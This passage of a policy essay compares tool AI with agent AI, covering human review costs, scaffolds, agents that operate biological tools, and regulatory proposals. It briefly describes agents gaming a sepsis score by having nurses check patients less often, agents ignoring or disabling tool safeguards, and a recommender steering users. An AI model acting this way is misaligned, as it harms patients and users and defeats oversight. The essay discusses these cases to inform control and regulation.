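| 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 240 seconds | 1 | 2 times |
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 180 seconds | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 12 seconds | 120 seconds | 132 seconds | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 1.2 seconds | 120 seconds | 121.2 seconds | 1.98 times | 101 times |

With the check in place, a tool that runs 100 times as fast is barely better than one that runs 10 times as fast, but the benefit of removing the check keeps growing as tools get faster. Gwern thinks this benefit may eventually justify using an agent that is worse than the person in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

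High-speed share trading already runs with few people involved. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern isn't very surprised, because a high-speed trading firm couldn't put many people into the process and stay profitable.

A reviewer can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. Under the formula given earlier, human review stops being useful once the tool's errors are rare enough.

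### Choosing data and computation

Gwern's other argument is that agents can be more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it picks doses at random, it needs about 1,000 tests. If it picks each dose after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about 10, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε for random data but only with the logarithm of 1/ε for chosen data, where ε is the acceptable error.

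A system that chooses its data can also explore situations that ordinary records leave out. Good Go players avoid terrible moves, so a program that has only studied their games may respond badly when an opponent makes one. AlphaGo began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

Gwern counts many other things as actions, such as a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to compute before answering. There is also a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only report, so with enough data it should match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps.

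This argument is weaker than it looks as a forecast about products. Language models select which words in a text to weigh most heavily, but that doesn't enable them to send an email. A developer can also let a system select its own training examples and then release a fixed program that only returns scores.

The argument is much stronger for systems that keep learning from the world after release, such as video feeds. Gwern reports that YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one that learned from the rewards its choices produced. One of its designers said in 2019 that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state", and called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model example of a tool, is still a tool. Google probably tests changes on its users to increase traffic and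 advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the directions change the road conditions that the software then measures.

### When a person is worth the wait

Amdahl's law limits how fast a hospital can process a single case, but the hospital can handle more cases by hiring more reviewers to work in parallel. So for many tools, the main question is whether review is worth its cost. That depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it.

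Suppose a company pays $2 to have someone check each output, and the checks prevent five errors per 1,000 outputs, so preventing an error costs $400. If each error does $1,000 of harm, the checks are worth having. But if victims have to prove negligence, and only one in five succeeds, the company expects to pay $200 per error and saves money by dropping the checks. Under strict liability, it must pay the full $1,000 even if it wasn't negligent, so it keeps the checks. This works only if victims learn what happened to them. If just one in three makes a claim, the expected cost falls to about $333 per error and the company drops the checks again.

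Speed also matters less when the output needs slow physical testing. Suppose a protein-design program takes an hour to propose an enzyme, a biologist takes a day to review it, and the laboratory takes six weeks to make and test it. Removing the biologist would save about 2% of the time. An agent might save more by choosing better experiments, since cutting the rounds of testing from ten to six would save 24 weeks. But a tool can also recommend the next experiment, and a biologist who takes a day to approve each recommendation adds only six days over the six rounds.

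Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many copies failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Drexler, whose 2019 report Gwern lists as further reading, argues instead that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents.

### Karnofsky's default picture

In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". A 2023 forum post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, asked how his prediction compared with Gwern's. One commenter credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as possible.

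The commenter's judgement looks even better in 2026, when the leading developers sell agents that write and run code, browse websites and operate other programs. So Karnofsky was wrong about how people would choose to use the most capable systems, though he was right that engineers could separate calculating from acting. The same language model can run as a chatbot or as an agent, which makes the acting step as easy to add as to leave out.

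His description still fits narrow systems. Sepsis alerts, face-recognition searches and AlphaFold mostly return outputs for people to act on, as they did before language-model agents existed.

Another commenter on the same post pointed out that chatbots usually interpret instructions sensibly, whereas earlier writers had feared that a machine told to fill a cauldron might flood the room. The commenter still took deception and power-seeking seriously, and was describing the chatbots of 2023, which had far less opportunity to act than later systems.

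### How a scaffold uses a predictor

A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, call other programs and act. Suppose a hospital has a sepsis model that only returns a risk score. An engineer could make it part of an agent as follows:

1. Someone writes a goal in ordinary language, such as reducing deaths from sepsis on one ward.
2. The scaffold passes the goal to a language model, with descriptions of the programs it may use. These include the sepsis model, the laboratory's ordering system and the pharmacy's.
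3. The language model replies with a request to run the sepsis model on a particular patient.
4. The scaffold runs the sepsis model and adds the score to the text that the language model reads.
5. The language model chooses what to do next, such as ordering a blood test, and the scaffold sends the order.
6. The scaffold records the result and asks for another step, until the language model reports that it has finished or a limit on time or cost stops it.

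The sepsis model's score used to go to a nurse, but now it goes to a program that can place orders. The model itself hasn't changed, so an inspector who compared its file with the approved version would find no difference.

An agent can also use the score in ways that a nurse wouldn't. It can run the sepsis model on thousands of imaginary records to find out what would lower a patient's score. If the hospital judges the agent by those scores, some of the answers will be dangerous. Some models treat frequent vital-sign checks as a sign of trouble, so the agent could improve its results by having nurses check patients less often. The sepsis model wouldn't have malfunctioned at any point. (Scientist AI has the same limit, since an honest predictor can serve a harmful agent.)

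This kind of connection used to take a programmer who understood each program's input and output. Language models can now read the documentation and write much of the connecting code.

### Agents that operate biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, published a brief in July 2026 on agents that use biological tools. These tools normally require expertise in both biology and computing. A user has to pick a suitable tool, prepare its input, write small programs to run it, interpret the output and often pass the result to another tool. An agent can help with all of these steps or carry some of them out. The Forum points out that an agent can lower the barrier by making existing tools easier to use, even if it doesn't advance biology.

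In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents for RAND. The agents carried out initial interactions with biological tools, an ability that could make the tools accessible to people with less expertise. Running a tool is much less than completing a useful design, let alone a dangerous one, and Lee and colleagues recommend targeted tests of whether the agents can design.

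The brief also warns that agents might help experts by refining many designs across several tools faster than a person could. This warning is based on conversations with specialists, and the brief doesn't estimate how likely this is. Physical work is still an obstacle, since language models didn't significantly help the novices in the laboratory study described earlier. That obstacle may shrink as more laboratories automate their work and accept instructions over the internet.

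Safeguards inside a single tool offer limited protection against an agent. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable these safeguards, and adds that agents may help users find an alternative to a restricted tool.

Agents do make misuse easier to detect and refuse, because a user normally has to explain the task in words, whereas a protein-design model receives a sequence that reveals little about its user's purpose. The agent's language model can refuse the task, and its developer can look for suspicious behaviour. According to the brief, the signs may be spread across many tool calls, pieces of code and data requests, so developers need different monitoring from what they use for chatbots. This advantage largely disappears if the user runs an open-weight language model.

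### What approval of one component misses

A regulator clears a sepsis alert based on evidence about scores that clinicians read. If a hospital's engineers connect the alert to an agent that orders tests and drugs, that evidence doesn't show how often the agent will order the wrong ones. The combination might well count as a new medical device in the United States or a new high-risk system in the EU, but someone at the hospital would have to recognise this and apply.

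Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 10-step task without error 82% of the time and a 50-step task only 36% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Real agents correct some of their mistakes and build on others, so the hospital has to test the whole system to find out how reliable it is.

Nobody could test every combination of tools in advance. The 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index form 639,015 possible pairs, not counting the language models and scaffolds that could connect them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a combination may have abilities that evaluators can't readily see when they test its parts separately.

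The scarcity of expertise used to be an unofficial control. Someone who could operate several biological tools together had probably trained for years and had colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. A risk rating that assumes an expert user becomes too low when agents can supply the expertise, even if the tool hasn't changed.

Approving each action separately can also fail, because many small actions can add up to something nobody can undo, as Sahoo (2026) points out in *The Controllability Trap*, a paper on military agents. Sahoo proposes a budget in which each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to reverse, and the agent has to stop and ask a person when the total reaches a set limit. For example, with a limit of 1, a hospital agent would stop after ordering ten blood tests at 0.06 each and changing one drug at 0.4. This would be useful in a scaffold, but someone has to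 choose the scores, and simple addition ignores the possibility that two actions are worse together than apart.

### Aguirre's limits and liability

Aguirre wants to stop anyone from combining strong autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system until people can guarantee its safety. *Compute accounting technical details*, the appendices to his essay, gives example limits of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Any cluster of chips capable of 10^18 operations per second would also need regular permission from a remote controller. A cluster of that size would take about 32 years to reach the training limit, so the checks would begin well below that limit.

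For systems within these limits, the requirements depend on how many of the three properties are strong.

| Strong properties | Example | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A mediocre sepsis alert | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | AlphaFold | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns many games | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
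| Three | AGI | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and a permanent off switch |

All the examples except the sepsis alert come from Aguirre. Neither the alert nor Robodebt would face any requirements, because the scheme is meant for powerful systems rather than bad ones. The scheme would cover some dangerous combinations, though. If a hospital connected the mediocre alert to an expert-level general language model, in a scaffold that acted on its own, the result would arguably belong in the bottom row, but the hospital would have to realise this and report it.

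Under Aguirre's proposal, strict liability would apply to harm from systems that are strong in all three properties. This liability would also be joint, so a victim could recover the full loss from any responsible party. Ordinary liability would still apply to systems that are weak, narrow, passive, provably safe or well below the computing limits. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". This is a good condition because a scaffold is a modest modification, so a developer couldn't call a language model passive just because it sold the model as a chatbot.

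A system's classification could change after release. Aguirre lists GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as lacking strong autonomy. Hobbyists put it into scaffolds within weeks of its release, with poor results. A better scaffold might make the same model count as autonomous.

The computing limits would be hard to enforce because the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip production would have to agree on them and let an international agency verify compliance. Aguirre says the technology for his policies exists today, though he concedes in the appendices that a lasting system would need changes to future chips. The limits also don't stop anyone from building a scaffold, since that involves no training. Liability works only if the victim can trace the harm and the defendant can pay. A student who publishes a free scaffold can't compensate anyone, so victims would sue the language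 model's developer, who might then restrict what all its customers can build.

### The Foresight Institute's scenario for 2035

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, has published a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers in which developers mostly stay with tools. In this Tool AI scenario, powerful systems with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents this and a companion scenario as plausible futures for 2035 and as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

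According to the scenario report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. This surprised a commenter on the Foresight Institute announcement, who had run a forum survey in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. That survey implied a permanent ban, and a reply on behalf of the project said people had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that keeps open the option of building AGI later. Neither group represents the public. Preferring tools for now is quite different from wanting to prohibit agents, and the scenario probably requires more than a preference.

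Without a prohibition, keeping AI tools non-agentic relies on every capable developer turning down profitable work. If 20 developers could build competitive agents and each independently had a 95% chance of abstaining, the chance that all would abstain would be 36%. Each developer would also know that the others were tempted. If the arrangement is temporary, someone must decide when it ends, and the companies best placed to build agents would gain the most from ending it early.

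### Regulating the combined system by its use

Regulators could instead judge the whole system by what people use it for. If software decides who gets antibiotics, the hospital would have to show that all of it works, including the language model, the scaffold and every tool they call. The FDA and the EU's AI Act already start from a product's intended use, so this would extend existing practice. It also suits narrow tools better than Aguirre's tiers, since a weak system in a serious role would face the same test as a strong one.

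Enforcement is difficult because a general agent has no fixed use. A company may sell one for office work, but a clinic manager can give it patients' records the same day. Regulators would have to monitor users, who far outnumber developers, and might learn of a use only after an accident. Test results also go out of date. A hospital could test its complete system in March, and the supplier could replace the language model in April. The hospital would need a contract that requires the supplier to give it notice and time to retest.

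A rule about use is easiest to enforce where an output becomes an action. An agent can't order a drug unless the pharmacy's software accepts the order, and a hospital can set that software to reject anything without a clinician's signature. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar safeguard for biology, screening DNA orders. But requiring a signature brings back the slow human step, so managers will have a reason to let the agent approve routine orders. Or they may keep the signature but increase the workload. A clinician who signs 300 orders in an eight-hour shift has just over a minute and a half for each.
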